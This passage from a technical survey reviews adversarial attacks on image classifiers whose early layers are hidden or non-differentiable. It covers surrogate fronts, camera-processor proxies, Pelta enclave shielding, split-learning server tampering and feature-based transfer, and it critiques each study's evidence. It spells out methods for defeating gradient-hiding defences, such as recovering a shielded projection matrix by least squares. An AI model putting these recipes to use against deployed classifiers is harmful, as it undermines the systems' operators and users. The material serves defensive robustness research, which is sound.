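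It would be wrong to conclude that the high MSE caused the weak attack, because BPDA uses only the networks' derivatives. Sitawarin and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the poor gradients:

1. The networks can't move pixels far enough. By the receptive-field formula, each output depends on inputs at most 11 pixels away in any direction, while the photos are 224 pixels wide. Cropping a photo and enlarging the result can move a pixel much further than that, and the network then sends the gradient to the wrong place.
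2. Training may have stopped at a poor solution.
3. The networks learned from unedited photos, but during the attack most of them receive photos that other edits have already changed.
4. The gradient passes through several networks in a row, and one bad one can spoil the result.

The fourth could be serious. Suppose the gradient from each stand-in has a cosine of 0.9 with the correct one. If the errors are independent and the edits preserve lengths, the cosines multiply, so after ten edits the cosine is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If one of the ten has a cosine of zero, the whole chain does too. A chain of identity functions doesn't accumulate error this way, because it is still the identity, and its gradient is wrong only to the extent that all the real edits together differ from the identity.

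The attack that combined exact gradients with trained networks fits this explanation. Most of the 26 edits were differentiable, so fewer than two of the ten in a typical chain needed a trained network. The attack was about as strong as the exact attack on the other version of the defence. But the edits that needed networks were two kinds of histogram equalisation, contrast stretching and a denoiser. These mainly change brightness and leave objects where they are, so a network with a short reach may have imitated them better.

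Sitawarin and colleagues didn't test the four explanations separately. Their results also can't show how MSE affects an attack, because all the networks met the same limit, leaving no comparison between a low and a high error. Nor did they measure how well each network's gradient matched the true one. The experiment does show that surrogates with an MSE below 0.01 can still be worse than no surrogate at all. A surrogate for a single fixed front could do much better at the same MSE, because it would avoid the problems of chaining and partly edited inputs.

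Randomness weakened attacks even when the gradients were correct. Sitawarin and colleagues then built a stronger defence from 33 edits with tuned settings, and the standard attack with averaged gradients left it with 70.79% accuracy. Using the same order of edits for all the draws within a step lowered accuracy to 51.44%. This biased the gradient estimates but made them vary less from draw to draw, which helped more than the bias hurt. The final attack lowered accuracy to 6.34% by using a different loss, giving more weight to the gradient that flows through the classifier's skip connections, and using an optimiser that combines several momentum terms. Anyone testing a classifier with a random front should therefore try to steady the gradient before concluding that the surrogate is at fault.

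### Camera processors

Phan and colleagues attacked a system whose front computed a fixed but unknown function. They showed ImageNet photos on a monitor, photographed them, and sent the RAW sensor data through one of two hardware image processors, the ARM Mali-C71 or the Movidius Myriad 2. A ResNet-101 classified the resulting RGB images. The attack changed the RAW data by up to ε = 2,000, which is about 3% of the range if the values are stored in 16 bits.

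Phan and colleagues use a convolutional surrogate that is larger than a plain stack of convolutional layers. A fixed first layer fills in the colours that each sensor pixel doesn't record. The rest is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, with direct links between stages of the same size. The shrinking lets each output pixel depend on a wide area of the image. They trained the surrogate on mean absolute error and don't report an MSE, so their results can't support any particular MSE threshold. Absolute error gives a few large mistakes less influence on training than MSE does.

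The trained surrogate's images looked much like the processor's, but attacks that used its gradients often failed. Phan and colleagues solved this by retraining it on images from its own attacks. They call the result a local proxy:

1. Choose the images to attack, and start from the surrogate that has already been trained on ordinary RAW data.
2. For one image, draw a bound at random between α and ε + α, where α is the attack's step size. With their settings, this is between 50 and 2,050.
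3. Run PGD within that bound on the surrogate and the real classifier, aiming at a random wrong class.
4. Send the resulting image through the real processor and record the output.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times for every image, and add all the new pairs to the training set.
6. Continue training the surrogate on the enlarged set.

Because the bound is random, the examples range from an attack's first small step to its full perturbation, in the directions the attack is likely to take.

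The final attack used the retrained surrogate on both passes and ran 30 steps of size 50. An attack counted as a success only if the real pipeline gave the randomly chosen wrong class. A harder version had to fool one processor without changing the predictions from the others.

| Pipeline under attack | Ordinary attack | Camera-specific attack |
|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 92.2% |
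| ARM Mali-C71 | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| Software with bilateral filter | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Software with colour interpolation only | 98.2% | 98.2% |

The table covers only retrained surrogates. Phan and colleagues report that the original surrogate had consistently lower success rates and did badly on the camera-specific attack even with a large ε, but they give the percentages only in a supplement. The paper shows one photo that the attack turned into a "Shetland" with the retrained surrogate but not with the original. This evidence supports the claim that retraining helps but doesn't show by how much.

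Their transfer results suggest that a tester with no trained surrogate, using colour interpolation as the stand-in, would have fooled the classifier about a quarter of the time. Images crafted for the simplest software pipeline, which only interpolates colours, made the classifier err on 25.2% of images from the Movidius processor and 23.3% from the ARM one. The retrained surrogates succeeded more than 93% of the time, even though their attacks had to produce one particular wrong class, so they must have captured much of what is specific to each processor. The camera-specific attacks support this. Images made for the Movidius processor fooled the classifier on the ARM processor 28.4% of the time with the ordinary attack, but only 4.3% with the camera-specific one.

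The method also worked for lenses. Phan and colleagues trained a surrogate to imitate the path from the monitor through the lens and sensor to the RGB image, and changed the picture on the monitor instead of the RAW data. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with the chosen lens and less than 10% of the time with the other.

Athalye and colleagues' attacks, by contrast, had largely failed with a stand-in on both passes. Retraining probably explains the difference, because it made this surrogate accurate on the images that the attack visits. But Phan and colleagues retrained it on the same photos they later attacked. This isn't a flaw in the attack, since a real attacker can do it too, but it means the success rates are for photos that had their own retraining pairs. To learn how the surrogate does on other photos, a tester would have to set some aside before step 2.

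### Shielded first layers

The results for Pelta, a defence that keeps a network's first layers in an enclave, appear to be strong evidence that hiding those layers works. Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023) simulated it on several image classifiers in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*. For the vision transformers, they hid the position vectors and the step that cuts the image into squares and projects each one. For the ResNets, they hid the first convolution, its batch normalisation and the ReLU. The attacks started from 1,000 CIFAR-10 photos that the classifier labelled correctly, with ε = 0.031. PGD took 20 steps. APGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size and can return to the best point it has found.

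| Classifier | PGD, no shield | PGD, shield | APGD, no shield | APGD, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 2.1% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |

The figures are robust accuracy, so a higher number is better for the defender. Hiding only 1.34% of ViT-L/16 raised its robust accuracy from nearly zero to nearly 100%. In a separate test, random noise within the same bound left the model 99.5% accurate, so PGD had almost no effect on the shielded model.

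The attacker in this test never trained a surrogate. It took the gradient at the first readable layer and enlarged it to the size of the image using a transposed convolution with random weights, which spreads each number over a patch of pixels. In terms of the chain rule, the attacker had the correct right-hand factor but used random numbers in place of the front's Jacobian.

This still did some damage to the convolutional networks. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that the gradient at their first readable layer keeps the image's layout, so even a crude enlargement puts large values roughly where they belong. A vision transformer's projection instead mixes the pixels of each square into a list of numbers with no layout. They recommend putting more layers of the convolutional networks in the enclave. But if random weights bring ResNet-56 down to 57.1%, a trained surrogate would probably do considerably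 more harm.

Whether the attacker can train a surrogate depends on which values are visible. The attacker can run any image through the local copy of the model and can read the unprotected layers' weights. In describing the design, Queyrut and colleagues list the shielded layers' outputs among the hidden values, which would leave the attacker without features to imitate. But in discussing running costs, they say that the last shielded output leaves the enclave so that the remaining layers can continue the calculation. Those layers run in ordinary memory and need that output as their input, so an attacker who controls the device should be able to record it. If something prevented this, the attacker could train a surrogate to reproduce the values one layer further on, because that layer's weights are known.

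For the vision transformers, the hidden step is just one fixed matrix plus a constant for each position, so the surrogate wouldn't have to be a deep network. ViT-L/16 cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 768 numbers each. Each output number therefore has 768 unknown weights and 196 unknown constants, 964 in total, and every image supplies 196 equations. Five images give 980 equations, so ordinary least squares could recover the matrix exactly if the images are varied enough. Small photos enlarged to this size are too smooth, but adding noise would fix that. The matrix is the step's Jacobian, so the attacker would have exact gradients again.

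Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge the problem in general terms, calling BPDA a fundamental pitfall for defences that hide gradients. But they argue that the attacker has limited time before the shared model changes, knows nothing about the hidden weights, and would need training resources comparable to those of the whole federated system if enough of the model were hidden. The last point may hold when a large part of the model is hidden, but not when only a single matrix is. They also say that Pelta offers no protection against black-box attacks.

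Queyrut and colleagues leave two attacks to future work. One replaces the hidden layers with the first layers of a publicly available model, which could work well if the defender started from the same model. The other trains a stand-in for the hidden layers. Queyrut and colleagues cite Sitawarin and colleagues' paper as evidence that trained stand-ins have limits, but the networks in that paper had to imitate chains of ten random edits, some of which moved pixels further than the networks could reach. Pelta's hidden layers, by contrast, are fixed, and for a vision transformer they are linear.

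The 99.2% is therefore the accuracy of ViT-L/16 against an attacker with a random backward pass. The experiment did not test the model's accuracy against an attacker who records pairs and trains on them.

### A server that trains a shadow front

A split-learning server could try to build a surrogate while the target is still in training. In the U-shaped form of split learning, which Shabbir and colleagues describe, the clients keep the last layers as well as the first, so the server sees neither their images nor their labels. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, studied SLADV (also called SPADV), an attack by such a server. Ten clients trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The clients held the first two layers and the last one, and the server held the 15 in between. The server therefore knew all the later layers except the last,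 which turns the server's output into classes.

The server trains a "shadow" front, two convolutional layers with skip connections, on its own unlabelled photos. Each training step runs as follows:

1. A client sends the features e(x) of one of its photos, x.
2. The server picks one of its own photos, x′, and computes the distance between s(x′) and e(x).
3. It adjusts the shadow front to reduce that distance.
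4. It returns the ordinary training gradient to the client, and adds α times the gradient of the distance. This pulls the client's front towards the shadow front.

The photos x and x′ are unrelated, so they are not pairs in the sense used so far. If the server only adjusted its own front, the best it could do in the long run would be to output the same typical feature array for every photo. Such a front has a Jacobian of zero and is useless for an attack. The method therefore needs the tampering in step 4, so a tester who can only observe cannot carry it out.

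To attack without the last layer, the server changes the image so that the output of its own layers points in a different direction. It minimises the cosine between that output for the original image and for the changed one. With 4,096 photos from CIFAR-100, Fan and colleagues measured these effects for different strengths of tampering:

| α | Accuracy without attack | Points lost under attack |
|---|---|---|
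| 0 | 80.36% | 15.15 |
| 0.1 | 79.35% | 26.45 |
| 1 | 78.23% | 35.22 |
| 10 | 76.23% | 38.01 |
| 100 | 77.34% | 41.58 |

The row with α = 0 is the closest to an ordinary security test, since the server doesn't alter the target. There the attack lowers the target's accuracy by about 15 points, less than half the loss at α = 1. The loss could grow with α because the shadow front became a better imitation, but the tampering also changed the target and may have made it easier to fool. An attack on the altered model with exact gradients would help to separate the two effects, but Fan and colleagues didn't run one. They also don't report the shadow front's error on matched inputs.

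The paper's theoretical argument limits the difference between the two fronts' gradients to at most about 2d/‖δ‖, where d is the largest distance between their outputs for any input and ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. The derivation needs a small perturbation, which makes this limit large unless d is smaller still. Training gives no direct control over d because it never compares the two fronts on the same photo, so the argument doesn't establish that their gradients are close.

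Fan and colleagues used a large perturbation, ε = 0.3 in a single step. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 77 brightness levels, whereas most of the attacks described so far used 8 or 16. The paper gives no figure for random noise of the same size, which might by itself cause much of the loss at α = 0.

The description of the attack is also incomplete. As described, the attack starts from a perturbation of zero, where the original and changed outputs are identical and their cosine is at its maximum of 1. The gradient there is zero, so a single step would leave the image unchanged. The actual runs must have differed, perhaps by starting from random noise. Anyone repeating the test would need to know how, because a random start of up to 0.3 per pixel could do damage by itself.

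SLADV did better than two established transfer attacks that trained a complete copy of the classifier on labelled photos. With 1,024 CIFAR-10 photos, SLADV lowered the target's accuracy by 31.42 points, while the other two lowered it by 19.15 and 20.88. Fan and colleagues ran the two established attacks with the settings from those attacks' original papers, so the perturbations may not have been equally large.

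With α = 1, even 128 photos from CIFAR-100 gave a loss of 20.31 points, and going from 4,096 to 8,192 brought no further gain. The depth of the hidden part had a clearer effect than the number of photos. When Fan and colleagues increased it from one unit to four, the loss fell from 35.22 points to 27.47 with the same shadow front, and to 30.30 with a shadow front deepened to match. When both they and the server used CIFAR-10 photos, the same change reduced the loss from 29.86 points to 15.89, or to 18.56 with the deeper shadow front.

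## Attack tests when the later layers must be imitated too

A tester who can record images and features but has no access to the tail must train surrogates for both halves of the classifier. Let t be the surrogate tail, so the whole surrogate is t(s(x)). Both factors of the attack's gradient are then estimates, so an exact copy of the front no longer guarantees a good attack. Suppose the gap between the top two scores depends on two features, with weights 3 and 1 in the real tail and 1 and 3 in the surrogate tail. The cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.6, so a Euclidean step in feature space that follows the surrogate tail achieves 60% of the gain possible for a step of that length, before the front adds any error.

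The tester could also ignore the features and train a copy of the whole classifier on its outputs. *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning*, by Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025), measures how much the features add to this approach. One attacker they consider is a customer of a split-inference service who can see the features but not the weights on either side of the split.

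### A surrogate in two parts

Recorded features may come as one long list of numbers, without the grid's width, height or number of channels. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues recover these from the statistics of the list:

1. Record the lists for a batch of images and compute the covariance between every pair of positions.
2. Look for square blocks along the matrix's diagonal. They appear because neighbouring features in a row of the grid tend to vary together, and their size is the grid's width, W.
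3. Assume that the grid has the same proportions as the image, which gives the height, H.
4. Divide the length of the list by W · H to get the number of channels.

For example, a list of 8,192 numbers from a square image with W = 8 must have 128 channels. With 512 lists, the method found the right width in every case tried, but very small batches sometimes gave unclear results. A tester with the system's documentation can skip this step.

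The tester starts with an ordinary classifier as the surrogate and splits it at some layer. The features there will rarely have the same shape as the target's, so the tester inserts two adapters at the split. The first reshapes the surrogate's features to match the recorded ones. It changes the number of channels with a 1-by-1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately, and then applies a ReLU. Next, it shrinks the grid with stride-2 convolutions or enlarges it with transposed convolutions, and interpolates to the exact size. The second adapter uses a convolution and interpolation to restore the shape that the surrogate's later layers expect. In this report's terms, s is the surrogate's early layers plus the first adapter, and t is the second adapter plus the later layers. If the target's features include negative values, the tester should check that the first adapter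 can output them, because a ReLU at its end would prevent this.

Both parts train together on the loss

α · ‖s(x) − e(x)‖² + β · L_out

The first term compares features, and the second, L_out, trains the full surrogate to classify. The form of L_out depends on what the tester can see. If the target returns probabilities, L_out is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the surrogate's probabilities differ from the target's. If the target returns only a class, L_out is the usual classification loss with that class as the label. If the tester sees no output, L_out uses the images' true labels instead.

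In most of the experiments, α and β were both 0.5, but the effect of those weights depends on how the code computes the first term. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues call it a mean squared error but write it as a sum. With 8,192 features, that term could dominate training if the code uses the sum and barely count if it uses the mean. Anyone reusing the weights needs to check which one the code uses.

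The joint loss also gives the surrogate front two goals that may conflict, matching the features and helping t classify. A tester could instead train s only to match the features, and train t on the recorded features paired with the target's outputs. The tail would then learn from exact inputs, though it would still receive s(x) during the attack. The study doesn't test this variant.

### Results on small photos

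Rossolini, Brau and colleagues attacked three classifiers already trained on CIFAR-10: VGG16, ResNet56 and MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. They split the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two halves with equal numbers from each class, trained the surrogates on one half and attacked images from the other. The surrogates were all based on VGG16 and started from random weights, and none of their training images had been used to train the targets. The researchers cut both surrogate and target after the second block of layers, then ran PGD for 20 steps on the surrogate without querying the target.

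The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the target at ε = 8/255, first for a surrogate trained without features and then for one trained with them. The values come from the charts in the study's author manuscript.

| Target outputs used in training | VGG16 | ResNet56 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 55% → 96% | 61% → 95% | 63% → 97% |
| Predicted class only | 47% → 96% | 60% → 94% | 60% → 96% |
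| None (true labels instead) | 42% → 86% | 45% → 81% | 49% → 87% |

Attacks succeeded more often when the surrogate was trained on the classifier's features than when it was trained on its outputs. On ResNet56, the success rate was 81% with features but no outputs, and 61% with probabilities but no features. One likely reason is that each image gives thousands of feature values (8,192 for a VGG16 cut after its second block) but only ten probabilities.

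The results at 8/255 are close to the maximum, since these targets have no defence and PGD with full access can fool such a network on every image, as it did with Queyrut and colleagues' unshielded ResNet-56. At 4/255, where success rates have more room to differ, using the features raised success on ResNet56 from 27% to 66%. MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM, which add momentum to the steps to transfer better, did about as well as PGD. With features and probabilities, they succeeded on 94% and 92% of ResNet56 images at 8/255.

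Some statements in the study don't match its charts. The introduction gives 96% for ResNet56, but the charted values add up to 95%. The text reports gains at ε = 8/255 of 27 points in the worst case and up to 51 points on ResNet56, but the charted gains are 34 to 49 points overall and 34 to 36 on ResNet56. The target is also cut after block 1 in the caption but after block 2 in the text. The text is probably right, because a separate test with the target cut after block 1 and the surrogate after block 2 gave only 61% on ResNet56. The learning rate is 0.005 in the journal article and 0.05 in the July 2025 preprint, with identical results, so one is presumably a misprint.

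On photos of house numbers, the features helped less. With both networks cut after block 2, using the features raised PGD's success at 8/255 from 62% to 79% on ResNet50, from 69% to 90% on VGG16 and from 74% to 85% on MobileNetV2. With both cut after block 1, success on MobileNetV2 was 73%, one point lower than without the features.

### Attacks that also query the target

A surrogate can also guide an attack that queries the target as it runs. The attack tries a step the surrogate suggests, checks the target's scores, and keeps the step if it helped. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues tested four such methods. One, GFCS, was allowed up to 100 queries and a change of at most 1.0 in Euclidean distance per image, or about 4.6 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. On ResNet56, features raised its success rate from 69.6% to 96.7% and reduced the average number of queries in successful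 attacks from 25.2 to 10.8.

The study describes the saving in queries as consistent, but its table has exceptions. On MobileNetV2 with a distance limit of 0.25, successful attacks took an average of 7.9 queries with features and 4.8 without. Comparing these averages is misleading because they exclude failed attacks, and features raised the success rate from 18.5% to 57.6%. The additional successes were probably on harder images that needed more queries.

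Using features raised GFCS's success rate on ResNet56 images from 86% to 98%, with at most 25 queries and no limit on distance. It also reduced the average distance from 0.78 to 0.42, or from about 3.6 to 1.9 brightness levels per pixel value.

Every success rate in the 100-query table equals a whole number of images out of 92 or 93, so each rate probably comes from that many images, although 5,000 were available. The margin of error is therefore about 9 points for the 69.6% rate and 4 points for the 96.7% rate. The 27-point gain between them is still clear, but differences of a few points between methods are not. The condition with no target outputs restricts only the surrogate's training, and the attack itself still uses the target's scores at every query. That may be why leaving out the outputs lowered success so little, with a rate of 95.7% on ResNet56.

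### Cutting the surrogate at the wrong depth

An outsider who doesn't know the target's architecture also doesn't know how many layers are in the front. To see how much this matters, Rossolini, Brau and colleagues cut each target after its first, second or third block and tried a surrogate cut at each of the three depths. They trained all the surrogates on features and probabilities. The table shows PGD's success at 8/255, with the surrogate's accuracy on unmodified images in brackets.

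| Target and its cut | Surrogate cut after block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, block 1 | 70% (79.6%) | 61% (79.8%) | 47% (72.3%) |
| ResNet56, block 2 | 79% (82.5%) | 91% (83.4%) | 86% (82.0%) |
| ResNet56, block 3 | 17% (17.7%) | 44% (71.3%) | 84% (84.3%) |
| MobileNetV2, block 1 | 71% (78.5%) | 63% (78.5%) | 42% (69.1%) |
| MobileNetV2, block 2 | 67% (60.8%) | 97% (85.1%) | 83% (78.6%) |
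| MobileNetV2, block 3 | 42% (53.5%) | 96% (85.5%) | 93% (82.2%) |
| VGG16, block 1 | 85% (81.9%) | 48% (74.9%) | 37% (67.2%) |
| VGG16, block 2 | 60% (62.4%) | 97% (85.9%) | 57% (74.0%) |
| VGG16, block 3 | 28% (43.9%) | 46% (56.4%) | 90% (84.5%) |

A surrogate trained without features scored 62%, according to the differences printed in the chart. All nine matched cuts beat that. The study calls the method fairly robust to moderate mismatches, but half of the twelve combinations that were off by one block did worse than 62%, and so did all six that were off by two. A tester who guesses the depth badly would therefore do better to throw the features away. (The 62% is the same for all three targets, while the earlier chart gives 55% for VGG16. With 55% as the baseline, two of VGG16's losses become small gains.)

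The receptive field explains part of this when both networks are VGG16. If each cut comes after the block's pooling layer, a feature at the end of block 3 can depend on a patch 44 pixels wide, which is wider than the 32-pixel image. When the target is cut there and the surrogate is cut after block 1, the surrogate's features depend on patches only 6 pixels wide. The adapter must shrink a 16-by-16 grid to 4 by 4, and if it does this with two 3-by-3 convolutions, the patches grow to 18 pixels wide, less than a third of the image's area. When the cuts are swapped, the adapter must produce the target's 16,384 features from the 4,096 numbers that the surrogate's third block outputs. In both cases the adapter's features are inaccurate, and they are the only input to the surrogate's later layers.

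Block numbers are only a rough measure of depth when the architectures differ. For MobileNetV2 cut after block 3, the best surrogate was cut after block 2.

Even a well-matched surrogate gained little when ResNet56 or MobileNetV2 was cut early. The features added 8 points on ResNet56 and 9 on MobileNetV2 when the cut came after block 1, compared with 29 and 35 after block 2. An early cut leaves more layers after it, and the surrogate must learn those from the outputs alone.

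### Choosing the depth by clean accuracy

The tester can't see which row of the table applies, but can train one surrogate for each cut and compare their accuracy on ordinary labelled images. All the surrogates can use the same recordings, so this takes no further queries. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues recommend choosing the most accurate one. They reason that a surrogate can classify well only if its early layers are deep enough to produce the target's features and its later layers are deep enough to use them.

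This rule picks the best cut in seven of the nine rows. In the other two, ResNet56 and MobileNetV2 cut after block 1, it picks block 2 instead of block 1, which lowers attack success by 8 or 9 points. The accuracies in those rows were almost tied, differing by 11 and 2 images out of 5,000.

However, each row has only three surrogates, and a correlation across three points has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant. Some of the agreement also comes from surrogates that failed to train properly. The surrogate that produced the 17% result classified only 17.7% of clean images correctly, and guessing would give 10%. The gradients of a network this inaccurate are of little use to PGD, so the 17% result doesn't measure how well a working surrogate of the wrong depth would transfer.

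Clean accuracy also doesn't predict how often attacks succeed. Two of the surrogates for MobileNetV2 had clean accuracies of 78.5% and 78.6%, but their attacks succeeded 63% and 83% of the time because the target was cut at different depths. When the researchers increased the loss weight α from 0 while keeping α + β = 1, accuracy improved only slightly but transfer improved clearly, with the best average at α = 0.5. A tester can use clean accuracy to reject a badly placed cut, but needs another measure to choose among surrogates that all classify well.

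### Feature error and other gaps

Feature error is the obvious candidate for that measure, but the study never reports it. The researchers must have had the figures, because training minimised the squared error. The normalised MSE for each of the 27 combinations would have shown whether it predicted success better than clean accuracy did. Without those values, the experiments don't show what success rate goes with a given MSE, so a 95% success rate doesn't support a threshold such as 0.01.

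The size of the gain also depends on a fairly weak baseline. The surrogates trained without features started from random weights and were trained on only 5,000 images. An attacker who had the 50,000 public CIFAR-10 training images, or a ready-made classifier, might do much better without any features. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues leave surrogates that start from pretrained weights to future work, and argue that attackers on industrial systems usually lack such models and data. That is reasonable for a specialised sensor, but less so for a camera that recognises everyday objects.

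All the images were 32 by 32 pixels and all the surrogates were VGG16, so the results may not carry over to larger photos or to vision transformers. The study also doesn't report how much the results vary when the same surrogate is retrained. The target called ResNet56 may be a ResNet50. The study lists a layer of it with 256 channels, but the standard ResNet56 for CIFAR-10 has at most 64, while ResNet50 has 256 after its first stage. The house-number test also uses the name ResNet50.

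### When the attacker has features but no pairs

In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied machines that share features. In one test, several cameras looked at objects on a table, as a group of drones might. In the other, self-driving vehicles exchanged features computed from simulated laser scans. Each receiver combined the incoming features with its own and located the objects around it. The attacker was one of the senders, and it changed each feature in its message by up to 0.1 instead of altering an image.

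The attacker did not have the receiver's weights, so it trained a surrogate with the same architecture and data as the real system. The table shows the receiver's average precision, a detection score out of 100, when two machines take part.

| Attack | Objects on a table | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.28 | 82.19 |
| Plain transfer | 66.21 | 81.31 |
| Transfer with domain adaptation | 42.59 | 72.45 |
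| Full access to the weights | 0.37 | 7.55 |

Plain transfer had almost no effect, even though the surrogate was as similar to the target as an outsider could expect to make it. Tu and colleagues explain that ordinary training doesn't directly constrain a network's intermediate features. Two networks that do the same task can therefore represent the same information differently, for example with their channels in a different order.

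A feature perturbation computed on the surrogate can raise the score it was meant to lower. Suppose the real tail computes a score of 3z₁ − z₂, and the surrogate is identical except that its two features are swapped, so its tail computes −z₁ + 3z₂. To lower the score, an attack using the surrogate's gradient raises the first feature by ε and lowers the second by ε. Applied to the real features, this raises the score by 4ε. An attack on the image would have transferred perfectly, because both networks compute the same score from the same pixels and so have the same gradient with respect to them. This is why Rossolini, Brau and colleagues could reach 61% on ResNet56 with a surrogate trained without access to any of the real features.

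Tu and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees other machines' messages but not the sensor data behind them, so it has no recorded pairs with which to train the surrogate's features to match the real ones. They used domain adaptation instead. A third network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish real messages from the surrogate's. The surrogate is trained to do its normal task and to produce features that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. Fan and colleagues' shadow front was also trained without pairs, but in their attack the server knew nearly all of the tail.

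The discriminator compares collections of features without checking whether each input gives the right ones. A surrogate could therefore pass with realistic features assigned to the wrong inputs, although its normal task rules out many such errors. The attack achieved 36% of the full-access drop in the table-top test and 13% in the vehicle test. Random changes of the same size had no effect, so the improvement came from the adapted surrogate. A further refinement lowered the two scores to 35.69 and 71.76, still far from the full-access results. The study did not test a version with pairs of inputs and features, but the remaining gap is a good reason for a tester to obtain some.

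### Split-inference attacks in 2026

An attacker who can alter features in transit doesn't need a surrogate front. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) examines an attack in which the adversary trains a variational autoencoder on collected features. This network compresses data into a short code and generates similar data from altered codes. The adversary encodes the features of a normal image, changes the code, and sends the decoded result to the server. The success rate varied with the layer at which the network was cut, and MobileNet behaved differently from AlexNet and VGG19. This attack tests the tail and the connection to it, so a high success rate doesn't mean that a slightly altered photo in front of the camera would fool the classifier.

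Other work from 2026 uses the same recordings to attack privacy instead. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) trains a model on image-feature pairs to reconstruct images from new features, and the adversary in *Position Matters* also tries to recover the input. Reconstruction can be harder than imitation when the front discards most of an image's detail, because many images then give the same features. Such a front may still be easy to imitate.

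## What studies of copied classifiers show about fidelity and transfer

None of the experiments on hidden early layers measured feature error and attack success across enough surrogates to relate the two. A few studies of copied whole classifiers come closer, reporting both how often a copy gives the target's label and how well attacks crafted on it transfer. Copies with higher agreement usually produced better attacks, but other studies got stronger attacks from surrogates that were worse classifiers. The two sets of results can be reconciled only by distinguishing between imitating a particular target and fooling many targets.

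### Label agreement and attack strength

Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, built surrogates for image classifiers whose architectures they knew. They had partial information about the target's weights and less than a tenth of its training images, but no access to its outputs. When they used more of the weight information, the surrogate agreed with the target more often and its attacks reduced the target's accuracy further. Each table cell gives label agreement, then robust accuracy (the target's accuracy under attack), on CIFAR-10.

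| Weight information | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% / 62.6% | 73.2% / 63.5% | 71.5% / 62.1% |
| Small amount | 77.1% / 54.5% | 75.7% / 56.2% | 73.2% / 63.5% |
| Medium | 87.5% / 5.7% | 86.1% / 5.3% | 82.7% / 35.9% |
| Large | 90.6% / 1.9% | 89.2% / 1.7% | 86.6% / 17.2% |
| Complete | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 4.6% |

Attack strength isn't proportional to the surrogate's agreement with the target. On ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell from 54.5% to 5.7% when agreement rose by ten points. Attack strength also differs between networks at the same agreement. At about 86%, the attack left ResNet-34 with 5.3% accuracy and VGG-11 with 17.2%. A second ResNet-34 surrogate, which used only part of the medium amount of weight information, agreed with the target more often (88.2%) but attacked it slightly less well (7.6%). Agreement may therefore not be what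 strengthened the attacks. Knowing more of the weights brings the surrogate's calculation, including its gradients, closer to the target's, and this also raises agreement.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, copied classifiers by querying them. Before querying, they pretrained the surrogate's feature layers on unlabelled photos with one of two kinds of autoencoder (BAE or DAE) or one of two contrastive methods (SimCLR or MoCo). The table lists their agreement figures at 2,000 queries alongside the success of FGSM at ε = 0.06, about 15 brightness levels.

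| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 attack success | STL-10 agreement | STL-10 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 41.3% | 58.6% | 36.8% | 20.0% |
| DAE | 45.0% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.2% |
| SimCLR | 70.2% | 82.7% | 62.4% | 32.0% |
| MoCo | 76.4% | 82.6% | 74.5% | 32.8% |

The contrastive surrogates agreed with the target far more often than the autoencoder ones and produced much better attacks. Within each type, though, higher agreement didn't go with much better attacks. DAE agreed with the target more often than BAE on both datasets, but its attacks were worse on both. On STL-10, MoCo's agreement was 12 points higher than SimCLR's, but its attack success was less than a point higher. With only two clear groups, it's also hard to tell whether the higher agreement or the contrastive pretraining improved the attacks.

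Agreement is a misleading guide to attack success when compared across datasets. A surrogate with 74.5% agreement on STL-10 had a 32.8% attack success rate, while one with only 41.3% agreement on CIFAR-10 reached 58.6%. With a perturbation bound of ε = 0.15, attacks from all four CIFAR-10 surrogates succeeded on between 86% and 90% of images, so a tester would see almost no difference between a good copy and a poor one.

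### Using the target's architecture

A surrogate can also resemble the target in its design. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, trained surrogates of six designs on CIFAR-10 and attacked targets of the same designs with PGD at ε = 0.031. For each target, they also trained four surrogates from an estimate of its architecture, which could contain mistakes. The figures are success rates over 5,000 attempts.

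| Target | Same architecture | Estimated architecture (four runs) | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.7% | 97.9–98.6% | 97.2% (ResNet-34) |
| ResNet-34 | 92.5% | 90.9–93.7% | 90.7% (ResNet-18) |
| ResNet-101 | 93.0% | 84.5–91.3% | 82.3% (ResNet-34) |
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 61.9–64.7% | 54.0% (ResNet-101) |
| VGG-16 | 74.3% | 55.2–77.4% | 86.6% (ResNet-18) |
| AlexNet | 62.7% | 56.8–68.4% | 40.0% (VGG-11) |

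The matching architecture performed best in five cases out of six, though by less than two points for the two smaller ResNets. The four estimated versions of VGG-16 differed by 22 points, so comparisons based on a single training run are unreliable. The exception, VGG-16, is still probably real, because all three ResNets attacked it more successfully than any of the five surrogates built to its actual or estimated design.

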